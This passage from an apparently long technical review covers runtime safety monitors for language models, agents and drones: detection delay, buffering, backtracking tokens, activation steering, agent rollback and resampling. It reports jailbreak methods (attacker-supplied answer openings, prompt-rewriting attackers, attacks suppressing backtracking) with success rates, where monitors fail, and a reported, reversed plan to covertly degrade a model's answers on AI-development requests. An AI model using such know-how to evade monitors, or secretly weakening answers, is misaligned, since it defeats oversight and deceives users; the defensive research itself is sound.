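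| Check only before irreversible tool calls | All of it, but no call that the monitor flags | Only at those calls |

Holding the whole answer is the safest choice for text, and it adds little delay when the answer is short. But a 2,000-token answer would leave the user looking at an empty screen for 25 seconds.

In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a way to check sentences without making the model wait. The model writes the next sentence into a hidden buffer while a smaller language model, the guard, reads everything up to the end of the previous one. They estimated the delay by replaying test answers that averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks, with 36 milliseconds per check. Pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds. Running the checks while the model wrote, at speeds up to 160 tokens a second, added only the 36 milliseconds needed to check the last chunk.

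The checks cause further delay only when they take longer than the writing. If a check takes g seconds, a chunk has c tokens and the model writes v tokens a second, each chunk adds

max(0, g − c/v).

With Yu and colleagues' figures, delay starts to build up above about 278 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the total delay was 102.5 milliseconds. A 400-millisecond check would be much too slow for this design. If the checks ran one at a time, at 80 tokens a second they would fall 275 milliseconds further behind with every chunk, or about four seconds over the whole answer. A slow monitor works only if it checks few chunks, as in the two-stage cascades.

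Small chunks also increase computation if the guard rereads the whole answer for each chunk. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares two versions of a safety classifier built on the Qwen language models. One rereads all the text so far after every 32 tokens, while the other processes each new token once. For a 1,600-token answer, rereading means processing 40,800 tokens instead of 1,600, unless the software stores its earlier work.

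Streaming text and then retracting it can work when the danger is an unintentional error. People read about four words a second, while the model in the example writes about 60. If the software removes a bad passage within 575 milliseconds, most readers will have taken in only two or three words of it. The method fails when the text itself is dangerous and the user wants it, because the user's program can store every token it receives. In that case the commit point is the moment the text leaves the server.

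An agent's tool calls give designers more control, since software can hold a call until a check finishes. If an agent makes 50 calls and three of them are irreversible, a 400-millisecond check adds 20 seconds when it covers every call but 1.2 seconds when it covers only those three. The designers must sort the calls correctly, though. Even a seemingly harmless web search is irreversible, because it sends its text to an outside company.

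A monitor that checks only the last, irreversible step can also catch a problem too late to save the task. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated cars that had to pass checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and finish within a fuel budget, and injected faulty planner commands. Without a monitor, the cars completed 44% of their missions. A monitor that checked only the current state detected 41% of the failing missions but left the success rate at 44%, because it often intervened too late for the car to complete the mission. A monitor that predicted several steps ahead before each command ran raised the success rate to 73%. An agent's monitor may likewise need to check the plan well before the agent reaches a payment or deletion.

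### How late the flags come

A buffer protects the user only if it is at least as long as the detection delay. That delay depends mainly on how early the harm becomes recognizable in the text, because the monitor's computation is fast. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) timed several streaming monitors at 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision. Even the slowest finished before an 8-billion-parameter model could write its next token.

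The delay is hard to measure because people disagree about which token makes a text harmful. For the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, annotators instead marked the first harmful sentence in each of 813 responses. The streaming classifier raised its first flag within that sentence in about 86% of cases. On 569 further examples that included the model's reasoning before its answer, it caught about 67% within 128 tokens, or 1.6 seconds at 80 tokens a second. If a product hides the reasoning from users, a late flag may do no harm as long as it comes before the answer starts.

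A monitor can flag a response earlier if it learns to predict whether the rest will be harmful. Kavumba and colleagues took the openings of responses, had four language models write four continuations of each, and used another model to score how harmful the results were. They then trained their monitor, StreamGuard, to predict each opening's average score. An opening that usually leads to harmful text therefore gets a high score before anything harmful appears.

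On the same 813 responses, StreamGuard flagged 92.6% by the end of the marked sentence, flagged 2.5% later and missed 4.9%. A Qwen3Guard classifier of the same size flagged 89.9% on time and 2.2% late, and missed 7.9%. Both raised false alarms on about 4.5% of harmless responses that resembled harmful ones. When Kavumba and colleagues trained on the worst continuation instead of the average, the on-time rate rose to 95.1%, but the false alarm rate rose to 6.8%.

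The on-time rates overstate how well a monitor would do in a live chat. A flag on the last word of the marked sentence counts as on time, but by then the user has seen the whole sentence if the stream is unbuffered. The marked sentence was also the first sentence of the answer in 91% of the examples, so a monitor could score well by using only the user's question.

Yu and colleagues also count from the start of the response, not from where the harm begins. Their guard flagged 90.5% of harmful responses within two sentences, averaged over five test sets. It also flagged 7.4% of safe responses at some point. Each extra check is another chance for a false alarm, so a false alarm rate measured on complete responses may be too low for a monitor that checks responses as they are generated.

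The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the technology company Ant Group, describes a test that addresses the bias toward early harm. Its 210 hand-checked examples include answers with a long harmless opening before the harmful part and safe refusals of harmful questions. The main measure is the chance that a token from a harmful part scores higher than a token from harmless text. Ant Group's own probe reached 0.96, a probe it trained with Anthropic's published method reached 0.95, and the best Qwen3Guard streaming classifier reached 0.89.

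This is some evidence that activations help to locate the start of the harm, though the probes and the Qwen3Guard classifiers were also trained on different data. The measure does not give the delay in tokens, which also depends on the alarm threshold. A team needs to measure the delay for its own monitor, on answers where the harm starts late.

Designers often add a little delay on purpose. The Qwen3Guard classifier raises a flag only after two suspicious tokens in a row, which adds 12.5 milliseconds at 80 tokens a second. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) proposes a more general rule that stops the model after k harmful tokens. A larger k reduces false alarms but causes more misses and later flags. The k tokens need not be adjacent, so the added delay depends on the text as well as on k.

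### A drone that waits for a slow model

Pausing is harder for a machine that keeps moving. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in drones. A delivery drone's landing site may be on fire or occupied by another drone. The drone's ordinary controller tracks position and speed, and cannot recognise these hazards. A language model can, but in the paper's timings GPT-4 took an average of 18.9 seconds to reason through a scene, and GPT-3.5 took 3.1. In that time a drone can fly out of reach of its safe landing sites.

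Their system, AESOP, therefore uses a fast detector as well as a slow model. An object-recognition program first describes what the camera sees. A small language model with 110 million parameters then turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The detector compares this embedding, e, with the embeddings eᵢ that it stored from earlier, uneventful flights. In its simplest form, the anomaly score is

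score = −max cos(e, eᵢ),

where cos is a measure of similarity that equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The score is high when nothing in the records resembles the current scene. The designers can set the threshold so that, for example, 95% of normal scenes fall below it. Description and embedding together take 53 milliseconds.

The fast detector flags only that something is unusual. To decide whether it matters, the slow language model reads the description and a list of options, then chooses to continue or to take one of several recovery actions, such as landing in a field or a car park.

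The planner keeps these options available in the meantime. At every step it computes a path to the goal and several recovery paths, each ending in a region where the drone can remain safely. The recovery paths must be identical for the first K steps, where K is the longest time the slow model should take. After a flag, the drone follows this shared stretch, so every option is still open when the answer arrives. In practice, the drone slows down while it waits, and it resumes its flight if the slow model finds no danger.

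Sinha and colleagues proved that if the planner can find such paths at the start, the drone will stay within its safety limits and always have at least one recovery path. Within a fixed time after the flag, it will also reach whichever region the slow model chooses. The proof assumes that the planner's model of the drone's motion is accurate and that the slow model answers within K.

They then simulated 500 flights in which something dangerous appeared at a random moment, and allowed the slow model 1.5 seconds.

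| Planner | Flights that reached the chosen region |
|---|---|
| Looks for a recovery path only after the slow model answers | 15% |
| Keeps recovery paths available, but flies on toward the goal while waiting | 23% |
| AESOP: keeps recovery paths available and follows their shared stretch while waiting | 100% |

The recovery paths available when the monitor raised a flag could be gone by the time the slow model answered, so having them ready was not enough. Nearly all the improvement came from changing what the drone did while it waited. The 100% means only that the drone could carry out whatever the slow model chose, not that the model always chose well.

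In a separate test using written descriptions of scenes for an air taxi, GPT-4 recognised 65% of the dangerous anomalies when it had to answer at once and 89% when it had time to reason first. False alarms on the harmless anomalies rose from 6% to 10%.

The team also flew a real drone that had to land on a red box. When another drone occupied the red box, the test drone diverted to a blue one, and when both were occupied, it went to a holding zone. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered the fast detector, but the slow model dismissed the alarm and the drone landed as planned.

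Sinha and colleagues chose K for these flights by timing 500 queries to GPT-3.5 and taking the 95th percentile, 4.3 seconds. About one answer in 20 should therefore come late, although none did during the flights. They don't specify what the drone should do when an answer is late. Any response policy that relies on a slow second opinion needs a default for when that opinion doesn't arrive in time.

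In a driving simulator, a version of the fast detector that worked directly on images flagged 5% of normal scenes on familiar roads but 57% of those on roads missing from its records. Such a detector would be unusable if every flag triggered an emergency landing. A false alarm that only slows the vehicle for a few seconds is much less disruptive, and by the cost rule, weaker evidence is enough to justify a less disruptive intervention.

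### Pausing a language model

A chatbot can pause in a similar way by freezing its output. When the first monitor raises a flag, the software stops releasing text while the model keeps writing to a hidden buffer. The buffer then has to cover only the detection delay and the 50 milliseconds needed to stop the stream. In the earlier example, this shrinks the buffer from 46 tokens to 14, so the usual lag falls from 575 to 175 milliseconds. Only users whose answers trigger a flag wait for the confirmation, and if the flag proves false, the software can release the held text at once. The second monitor can also take longer, whereas without the freeze, a three-second check would need a buffer of 254 tokens, which is longer than many whole answers.

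The text a user has seen when the output freezes must be safe to read on its own, and text that stops at "You can take both" would not be. Releasing text in whole sentences prevents such mid-sentence cuts, but a complete sentence can still mislead if the warning comes in the next one.

Pausing an agent can mean blocking every call that changes something while still letting it read files. That works poorly if the agent is halfway through moving a company's database, since a pause may leave the company's website down. For risky steps like this, the designers have to prepare a way to undo the step before it begins, for example by making the agent copy the database first. Like the drone's recovery paths, the copy takes some time on every run, including the many in which no monitor raises a flag.

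## Correcting the same model's output: backtracking and steering

When a flag comes in time, backtracking and steering both keep the primary model in use. This is usually faster than bringing in another model or a person, but it depends on the model that has just gone wrong.

### Teaching a model to take text back

An unsafe opening often leads a language model to write more unsafe text. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) lets a model start over by adding a reset token to its vocabulary. When the model writes this token, the software discards everything before it and shows the user only what comes after.

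They trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, in two stages. In the first stage, the model saw a request and the opening of an unsafe answer, and learned to produce the reset token followed by a safe answer. The training gave it no credit for predicting the unsafe words, since that would have made them more likely. In the second stage, the model learned from pairs of answers to prefer resetting from an unsafe opening to a safe answer over finishing the unsafe answer, and to prefer finishing a safe answer over resetting and producing something unsafe. The data consisted of 1,367 pairs about safety and 12,260 about general helpfulness.

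After the first stage, Llama used the reset token on only 0.2% of the harmful test requests. After the second, it used the token on 49.9%. It gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of 1,033 harmful requests, compared with 5.2% for a Llama trained on the same data without resets. For Gemma, the figures were 6.1% with resets and 10.8% without. Since the Llama without resets already handled about 95% of these requests safely, many of the resets probably discarded text that would have ended harmlessly.

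The user no longer sees the discarded text, but it stays in the model's context, so the model can still read its first attempt while it writes the second. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this helps make the second attempt safer.

On the harmful requests, users waited about a second longer for the first word they would keep, and the system delivered about 12% fewer useful tokens per second. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests. An operator can make resets rarer by subtracting a constant from the reset token's score before sampling each token, which works like raising a monitor's alarm threshold. Subtracting 5 removed most of the delay and left safety about the same, while subtracting 20 doubled the share of unsafe answers.

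Resets reduced the success rate of every attack tested, but by very different amounts. When attackers supplied the opening of the answer, their success rate against Llama fell from 85% to 2.6%. That attack closely resembles the training, in which the model was also given an unsafe opening. Against a program that rewrites prompts, the success rate fell only from 84% to 37%, even though Llama reset in 84.5% of its answers. Only 15.5% of the answers contained no reset, so at least 21.5% of all attempts must have ended in a harmful answer after a reset. A reset removes the bad answer but leaves the prompt that caused it. Zhang and colleagues mention that an operator can prevent these answers by sending a fixed refusal whenever the reset token appears.

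### Returning to the bad passage

Resetting is wasteful when a model has written several pages of correct code and one offensive comment. Sel, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BSAFE*, trained models to repair only the offending passage. The model writes a backtrack token, copies the passage word for word, writes a replace token, then writes a new version and continues. The software uses the copy to find the words to remove. Each safety policy can have its own pair of tokens, so an operator could, for example, turn off corrections about medical information for a medical researcher.

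To create training data, Sel and colleagues had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model generate 128,000 questions and answers in which harmful sentences appear partway through, each followed by a harmless replacement. They then tested the trained models on 100 answers that begin helpfully and turn toxic, with the attacker supplying the text up to the middle of the toxic part. An ordinary Gemma 2 9B continued harmfully in 52% of cases, compared with 45% for a version trained to reset and 9% for a version trained to backtrack. The test favours backtracking because its answers have the same form as the backtracking training data. Sel and colleagues concentrated on attacks in which the attacker supplies part of the answer, and they note that other kinds of attack need further research.

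Their checks on mathematics problems showed no loss of quality, but a later paper by an overlapping team found a serious loss on chat requests. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary model with one trained on the kind of data used in 2025. A language model acting as judge preferred the ordinary model's answers 71.8% of the time. The generated answers in the training data had been generic and rather poor, and the model apparently learned to write like them.

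The 2026 design therefore starts from good answers that the model itself has written. A program inserts a harmful passage at a plausible point, so the developers know how many tokens the model should take back and how the answer should continue. The model learns to write a token for the kind of violation and then a token that means "go back X tokens", so it doesn't need to copy anything out. The software removes the last X tokens from the output, but the model's context again keeps them. After training on the new data, the model's answers were about as good as the ordinary model's, winning 49.4% of comparisons.

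After 300,000 such examples, the model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and receives a reward for each. Another language model, the critic, looks for violations and assigns these rewards:

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe answer without backtracking | +1 |
| Wrote something harmful and left it in | −1 |
| Took back a harmful passage and continued well | +1 |
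| Took back a harmful passage but continued badly | −0.2 |
| Took back a harmless passage | −0.5 |

These rewards imply an alarm threshold. Suppose the model has just written a passage that is harmful with probability p, and the rest of the answer will be fine. Leaving the passage in earns an average reward of (1 − p) − p. If the repair always works, retracting the passage earns p − 0.5(1 − p), which is better when p is above 43%. If the repair always fails, retracting it earns −0.2p − 0.5(1 − p), and the threshold rises to 65%. As in the cost rule, a poor fallback makes it sensible to wait for stronger evidence. A developer who worries more about harm than about needless corrections could lower the threshold by making the −1 penalty more negative.

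On harmful requests from a collection of real chats, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers 27% of the time before this training and 1% after. Most of the gain came from backtracking rather than from the model becoming more cautious. In a separate comparison, an ordinary model gave harmful answers 24% of the time and the trained model 1%, but the trained model's rate rose to 18% when Sel and colleagues blocked the backtracking tokens. When they blocked the tokens only in the middle of answers, the rate was 7%. The critic doesn't need to be excellent. With one that was right 82% of the time instead of about 98%, the rate was between 2% and 4% across the models.

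| | Reset (2024) | Copy and replace (2025) | Go back X tokens (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the user loses | The whole answer so far | The bad passage | The bad passage |
| Text that stays in the model's context | The discarded answer | The bad passage, twice | The bad passage, once |
| Extra writing for each correction | A new answer | A copy of the passage, then a replacement | Two tokens, then a new continuation |
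| Harmful answers to plain harmful requests | 5.2% → 1.5% (Llama 3 8B) | No comparable result | 27% → 1% (Llama 3 8B) |
| Success when the attacker supplies part of the answer | 85% → 2.6% (Llama 3 8B) | 52% → 9% (Gemma 2 9B) | 81% → 3% (Llama 3 8B) |
| Success of an attack built to suppress backtracking | 73% → 21% (Llama 3 8B) | No result | 4.3% to 4.7% after training |

The requests and judges differ between columns, so the designs can't be ranked from the table. There is better evidence that the 2026 design uses fewer tokens. On answers that contained a correction, it used about 73 fewer than the 2025 design, which saves about 0.9 seconds at 80 tokens a second.

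### Backtracking that a monitor forces

In all three designs, the model raises the flag itself, so there is no separate monitor to run and no delay between the flag and the response. But the same network writes the bad text and decides whether to withdraw it, so an input that causes the bad text may also prevent the correction. This is a common-cause failure, and the attacks on Gemma look like an example. When the automatic program rewrote its prompts, Gemma reset in only 23.5% of its answers, and 60% of the attacks succeeded.

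A separate monitor can force backtracking on a model with no special training. The software stops the model, deletes the last tokens and their stored computations, and restarts it. This prevents the bad text from influencing what follows, but it also leaves no sign in the context that anything went wrong. The model restarts from the same state, so only random sampling can change its output. If the model has learned that a dangerous drug combination is safe, it will probably write the same advice again, and drawing more samples may not help much. The software can signal the problem by adding a short warning to the model's input, or by writing the reset token itself if the model has been trained to use one.

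Zhang and colleagues qualify their results by noting that harmful text is often easy to recognise once written, but a false claim or a reasoning error may not be. The evidence for backtracking is therefore weaker for the medicines case than for requests to write something vile.

### How far to go back

How far the software backtracks matters when a flag comes late. If the bad passage began 40 tokens ago and the software deletes 20, the model continues from text that is already bad. If the software deletes 400, it also removes good text, and at 80 tokens a second the user waits five seconds while the model replaces what was deleted.

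The monitor's detection delay gives a first estimate of how far to back up. Suppose the bad passage began no more than 20 tokens before the flag in 80% of cases, and no more than 100 in 95%. Rewriting the last 20 tokens takes 0.25 seconds but leaves some bad text in place after one flag in five, while rewriting the last 100 takes 1.25 seconds and leaves some after one flag in twenty. The extra second is usually acceptable, so designers should err toward backing up too far as long as the user hasn't seen the text.

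The software should also go back to a place where a sentence or an argument begins. In the medicines case, the flag came after "You can take both as long as". Deleting only the last three words would leave "You can take both", and the model would have to continue from an answer that already approves the combination. Going back to the start of the sentence lets the model begin with "Don't" instead.

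Even harmless text can be a bad place to restart. For the *SingProbe Technical Report*, Ant Group took 500 requests, each with the safe opening of an answer, recorded its probe's score at the end of each opening, and had the model write eight continuations. About 2% of continuations became unsafe where the score was lowest, compared with 43% where it was highest. A monitor that stores its past scores can therefore be used to find the last point where the risk was still low and restart there, which may be well before the first harmful word.

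The probe was also useful for judging the new attempt early. In a harder test, Ant Group used 16 openings that often led to both safe and unsafe answers, and generated 384 continuations of 64 tokens. Dropping the half with the highest probe scores cut the share of unsafe endings from about 76% to 53%, the lowest share possible when dropping half. Since most of the remaining endings were still unsafe, the software should probably go back further or give up on the answer for openings like these.

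The commit point limits all of these corrections. With a buffer of 46 tokens, the software can delete at most 46 without the user noticing. If the bad passage began earlier, the software can only retract text visibly or write a correction below it.

### Undoing an agent's actions

An agent's actions have effects outside its context, so rolling it back means undoing those effects as well as restoring its context. For example, suppose an agent orders a laptop, and the software then deletes its last ten steps, including the order, from the context. If the order still stands, the agent has no record of it and may order another laptop.

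The simplest way to undo an agent's actions is to restore a checkpoint, a saved copy of everything the agent can change. For an agent that writes code alone in a folder, the checkpoint is a copy of the folder plus the text up to that point, and the software can restore both within seconds. Checkpoints work badly for anything other people use at the same time. Restoring an hour-old copy of a company's database would erase an hour of everyone's work. Databases can also hold changes as provisional until the program confirms them, but other users may have to wait in the meantime, so this suits steps that take seconds rather than hours.

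Where the software can't restore the old state, it may be able to run a compensating action, which counteracts the original one, such as cancelling a booking, refunding a payment or withdrawing someone's access. Database engineers have used this method for long jobs since the 1980s. The software records how to undo each step before running it, and after a failure it undoes the completed steps in reverse order. The result is rarely identical to the starting point. A cancelled booking may cost a fee, and someone who had access for ten minutes may have copied the files.

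Suppose an agent is organising a conference. It has created a shared folder, booked a hall with free cancellation until Friday, and emailed 40 invitations. It is about to pay a catering deposit when the monitor flags it, and a check shows that the agent booked the wrong date. The software can hold the payment, delete the folder and cancel the hall, but it cannot unsend the emails. A correction will reach most guests, but some may already have bought train tickets. A designer might have thought of the payment as the dangerous step, but the agent passed its commit point when it sent the invitations, so the check on the date should have come before then.

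A workable definition is therefore that an agent's state is recoverable if the software can still undo, at an acceptable cost, every step since the last good checkpoint. The definition has to include the time limit on each undo, because the hall booking stops being reversible on Friday. It also has to allow for compensating actions that fail, for example because the booking site is down.

Letting the flagged agent plan its own clean-up would be unwise, since whatever caused the error may also affect the repair. Ordinary software can run a prepared list of undo steps without consulting the model. After that, the agent needs some record of what happened, or it may repeat the mistake. Even a clean undo doesn't guarantee a better second attempt, as Vasudev and colleagues showed in question-answering tests.

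### Steering for a short stretch

Steering leaves the existing text in place and changes what the model writes next. The software can add a fixed list of numbers v to the model's activations h at some layer, so that the next layer receives h + αv, where α sets the strength. It can switch on an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for one purpose. It can also change the scores of the candidate tokens just before one is sampled.

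Leaving any of these on permanently disturbs answers that needed no correction. Ant Group found this with a medical language model of 100 billion parameters. The model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 66.7 to 60.0 when steering was always on, but didn't change when steering began only after a flag, because the monitor raised no flags on mathematics.

The *SingProbe Technical Report* describes Ant Group's flag-triggered system, SingProbe-Med. Its monitor reads the model's activations and estimates whether the text is making a claim that matters medically, whether the answer as a whole is heading for a harmful conclusion, whether an error is likely within the next 32 tokens, and whether one has just become recognisable. Steering can start only when the claim matters medically. It then starts if the risk of a harmful conclusion is high, or if that risk is moderate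 and an error is likely soon or has just become recognisable.

For the steering, the developers trained an adapter on answers that contain medical errors, such as wrong doses or drugs that a particular patient must not take. The model with this adapter is a deliberately bad adviser. After a flag, the software computes every candidate token's score both with and without the adapter, and combines the two:

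new score = (1 + α) × normal score − α × bad adviser's score.

Suppose the answer so far is "Take one tablet", the normal model scores "twice" at 5 and "once" at 4.5, and the bad adviser scores them at 6 and 3. With α = 3, the new scores are 4 × 5 − 3 × 6 = 2 for "twice" and 4 × 4.5 − 3 × 3 = 9 for "once", so "once" now ranks above the bad adviser's preferred word. In this version, only the normal model's 100 highest-ranked tokens are eligible, so the subtraction can't bring in nonsense. The steering stops after 64 tokens.

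Steering had a modest benefit. Of the answers that contained an error without steering, 11.7% became safe and a further 12.6% became uncertain. Of the answers that were safe without steering, 2.5% were no longer safe. Longer but weaker steering made 12.6% of the erroneous answers safe, and 1.8% of the safe answers were no longer safe. Many errors got through because the monitor missed them or reacted late. At a setting with at most 10% false alarms, it caught 52% of harmful answers. In 55% of the harmful answers where it started steering, it did so by the time the error was recognisable.

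Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model errs. If 5% of answers contain an error and these rates hold, steering 1,000 answers for 64 tokens would make about 6 of the 50 bad ones safe and spoil about 24 of the 950 good ones. Steering would increase the number of safe answers only if more than about 18% contained errors beforehand. Correcting an answer that recommends an overdose may matter far more than keeping a good answer from becoming vague, so a hospital could still reasonably accept four spoiled answers for each repair. On HealthBench, a general test of medical answers, steering started on 4.7% of questions and the score rose slightly, from 88.8 to 90.1.

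The short window matters mainly for speed. Ant Group estimates that an answer takes an average of 39.2 seconds with the short window, 37.3 seconds without steering, and 60.9 seconds with the bad adviser running throughout.

In *SafeRI*, Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026) built a similar system for models that read images as well as text. A small classifier reads the model's final layer at each step, and a score above 0.8 switches on a safety adapter for the next eight tokens. Each further flag restarts the count. The adapter always acts one token late because the model computes its next-token probabilities at the same time as the activations the classifier reads. Ma and colleagues trained the adapter on answers cut off just before they turn harmful, followed by a sentence such as "I should stop here" and a safe continuation.

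On a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, turning the adapter on only after a flag raised the average score on five safety tests from 86.6 to 88.9, while general ability hardly changed, going from 67.9 to 67.6. With the adapter always on, safety was slightly higher, at 89.4, but general ability fell to 60.4. The system did little against a determined attacker. A language model that kept rewriting its requests succeeded within ten attempts in 25.3% of cases without the system and 24.1% with it.

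Depending on the model and test, between 3.9% and 8.0% of the adapter's activations were false alarms on harmless text. These are shares of activations, not of harmless answers. Most of the test requests were risky by design, so false alarms would probably make up a much larger share in ordinary use, where harmful requests are rare.

The right length for the window is hard to predict. Ma and colleagues got their best results with eight tokens. A window of twelve removed the safety gain, and a window of four lowered general ability by almost three points. It is not obvious why a shorter intervention would harm general ability more, so a team should expect to measure the effect of window length on its own model.

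### Detecting errors without correcting them

Both systems use one component to detect trouble and another, trained separately, to correct it. Using the probe for both would be simpler. A probe's weights define a direction in the activations along which good and bad cases differ, so shifting a bad case's activations along that direction toward the good cases might turn it into a good one.

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering could correct factual errors in seven language models of 117 million to 7 billion parameters. The models answered 500 trivia questions, and the researchers trained probes to tell from the activations whether an answer was wrong. They then took the difference between the average activations for wrong and right answers and added it to one layer just before the model began its answer, trying three strengths in each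 direction. The share of wrong answers that became right was 0% in all 42 combinations of model and strength.

The probes were only moderately good. Given one right and one wrong answer, they ranked the pair correctly 58% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the five models with at least 410 million parameters, the probability that the model assigned to its own answer was a better detector, but that probability is available only after the model has answered.

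Roy and colleagues offer two explanations that their data can't separate. The direction may accompany errors without causing them, or a single push at one layer may be too crude to correct them. Either way, it is odd that steering corrected no answers at all, since even a random disturbance would normally turn a few wrong answers into right ones. Perhaps the push was too weak to change the answers, or strong enough to garble them. The experiment is good evidence against this method, but weak evidence about steering over many tokens or in much larger models.

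There is also a more basic reason to expect steering to have trouble correcting factual errors. Refusing is much the same behaviour whatever the request, so one direction or one adapter can plausibly produce it, but the right answer to a factual question changes with the question, and no single direction can contain them all. If a model doesn't know which drugs interact, steering may make it more hesitant, but it can't supply the missing fact.

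### Fable 5's hidden steering

Steering a model toward *worse* answers doesn't require facts the model lacks, and in June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would do this deliberately. The system card for Claude Fable 5, a safety document released with the model on 9 June, described a new safeguard for requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Willison (2026) quoted the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic would limit Fable 5's effectiveness on these requests by changing the prompt, steering the activations or using small adapters, rather than handing the requests to another model, and "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". The company expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

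Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the company's reasons for withholding help. Anthropic worries about speeding up other developers who build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it's unsure how severe the risk is. Its terms already forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models, but terms alone won't stop developers who are willing to break them. These reasons don't explain why the safeguard had to be invisible. One likely motive is that a visible notice would alert rule-breakers that the classifier had caught them.

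*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports fierce objections to the policy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote that it made Anthropic look "anti-science". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, which would increase its power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolies. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, feared that it would make the model less helpful with the AI side of research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

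Some critics objected more to the secrecy than to the restriction. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* found the visible biology and cybersecurity filters frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's position, and called the hidden safeguard the damaging part. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, accepted that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to refuse such help but judged the hidden safeguard a serious mistake.

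The cost rule supports the complaint about secrecy. A user who sees a false alarm can rephrase the question, complain or use another model, but one who doesn't see it may build on a deliberately weakened answer and discover the problem weeks later, or never. Hiding the response therefore raises k, the cost of intervening in a harmless case. It also deprives the developer of complaints, one of the main ways to find out how many flags are false. The harm extends beyond the 0.03%, because anyone who gets a poor answer about machine learning now has to wonder whether it was deliberate. SingProbe-Med also steers without telling the user, but toward the accurate medical answer that the user wants.

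Anthropic backed down within a day. On 10 June it told Goldman that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and apologised. Flagged requests would instead go to the weaker model Claude Opus 4.8, as those about cybersecurity and biology already did, and users would see a notice every time. Programs using the model through Anthropic's developer interface would receive a reason for the refusal. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June to describe the new safeguard. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

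## Resampling, and why more tries may not help

Resampling leaves the primary model unchanged and relies on chance. The software discards the flagged continuation and draws another, starting either from the beginning of the answer or from an earlier point within it. The simplest version accepts the first draw that the monitor doesn't flag. Another version, best-of-K, makes K draws and keeps the one with the lowest risk score. The designers also cap the number of tries, and if every draw is flagged, the system usually refuses.

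### How often an accepted draw is bad

Suppose each draw for a particular request is bad with probability p, and the monitor has detection rate d and false alarm rate f. A draw is bad and gets past the monitor with probability p(1 − d). It is good and gets past with probability (1 − p)(1 − f). The chance that an accepted draw is bad is therefore

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

The same monitor can give good protection on one request and very little on another, depending on how often the model gets each one wrong. With d = 0.9 and f = 0.05, if the model gets a request wrong 20% of the time, the share of wrong answers among those that pass the monitor is 0.02/0.78, or about 2.6%. If it gets the request wrong 95% of the time, that share is 0.095/0.1425, or about 67%.

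The number of tries doesn't appear in the formula. If the draws are independent, a draw that passes on the ninth try is exactly as likely to be bad as one that passes on the first. Extra tries only make it more likely that the system delivers something. For the request with p = 0.95, the outcomes are:

| Cap on tries | Good answer | Bad answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 9.5% | 85.8% |
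| 5 | 17.9% | 35.8% | 46.4% |
| 20 | 31.8% | 63.6% | 4.6% |

Here, a higher cap on tries mostly replaces refusals with bad answers. For the request with p = 0.2, a second try is worthwhile because it raises the share of good answers from 76% to 93% and the share of bad ones only from 2.0% to 2.4%.

Iyengar (2026) proves the same result in a slightly different form in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. If a is the chance that a draw is both good and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted, the chance of delivering a good answer within N tries is (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N). This chance never exceeds a/s, however large N is.

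More tries can help indirectly, by making a stricter monitor practical. A monitor multiplies the odds that an accepted draw is good by (1 − f)/(1 − d), which is 9.5 in the example. Suppose the designers lower the alarm threshold until d = 0.99 and f = 0.5. The multiplier rises to 50, and the chance that an accepted draw is bad falls from 67% to about 28% on the hard request. Each accepted answer then takes an average of 29 draws instead of seven.

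Iyengar found this pattern in data from a coding agent that fixes real software bugs. With one attempt per bug, filtering the fixes through a language model checker cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some correct fixes and the agent could not try again. The paper's planning method chose no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

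### Repeated flags as evidence about the request

In practice, nobody knows p for a new request, but each flag is evidence about it. Suppose 95% of requests are easy, with p = 0.2, and 5% are hard, with p = 0.95. The example monitor flags 22% of draws on easy requests and about 86% on hard ones, so each flag multiplies the odds that a request is hard by almost four.

| Flags so far | Chance that the request is hard | Chance that the next draw is bad if it passes |
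|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3% |
| 1 | 17% | 5% |
| 2 | 44% | 11% |
| 3 | 76% | 26% |
| 4 | 92% | 47% |

A system that discards flagged draws without recording them will treat the fifth draw like the first, although a pass on the fifth means much less. The response policy should therefore count flags and stop resampling when the value in the last column gets too high.

Real tasks vary at least this much in difficulty. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B averages a 27% success rate per try on a set of 128 competition mathematics problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

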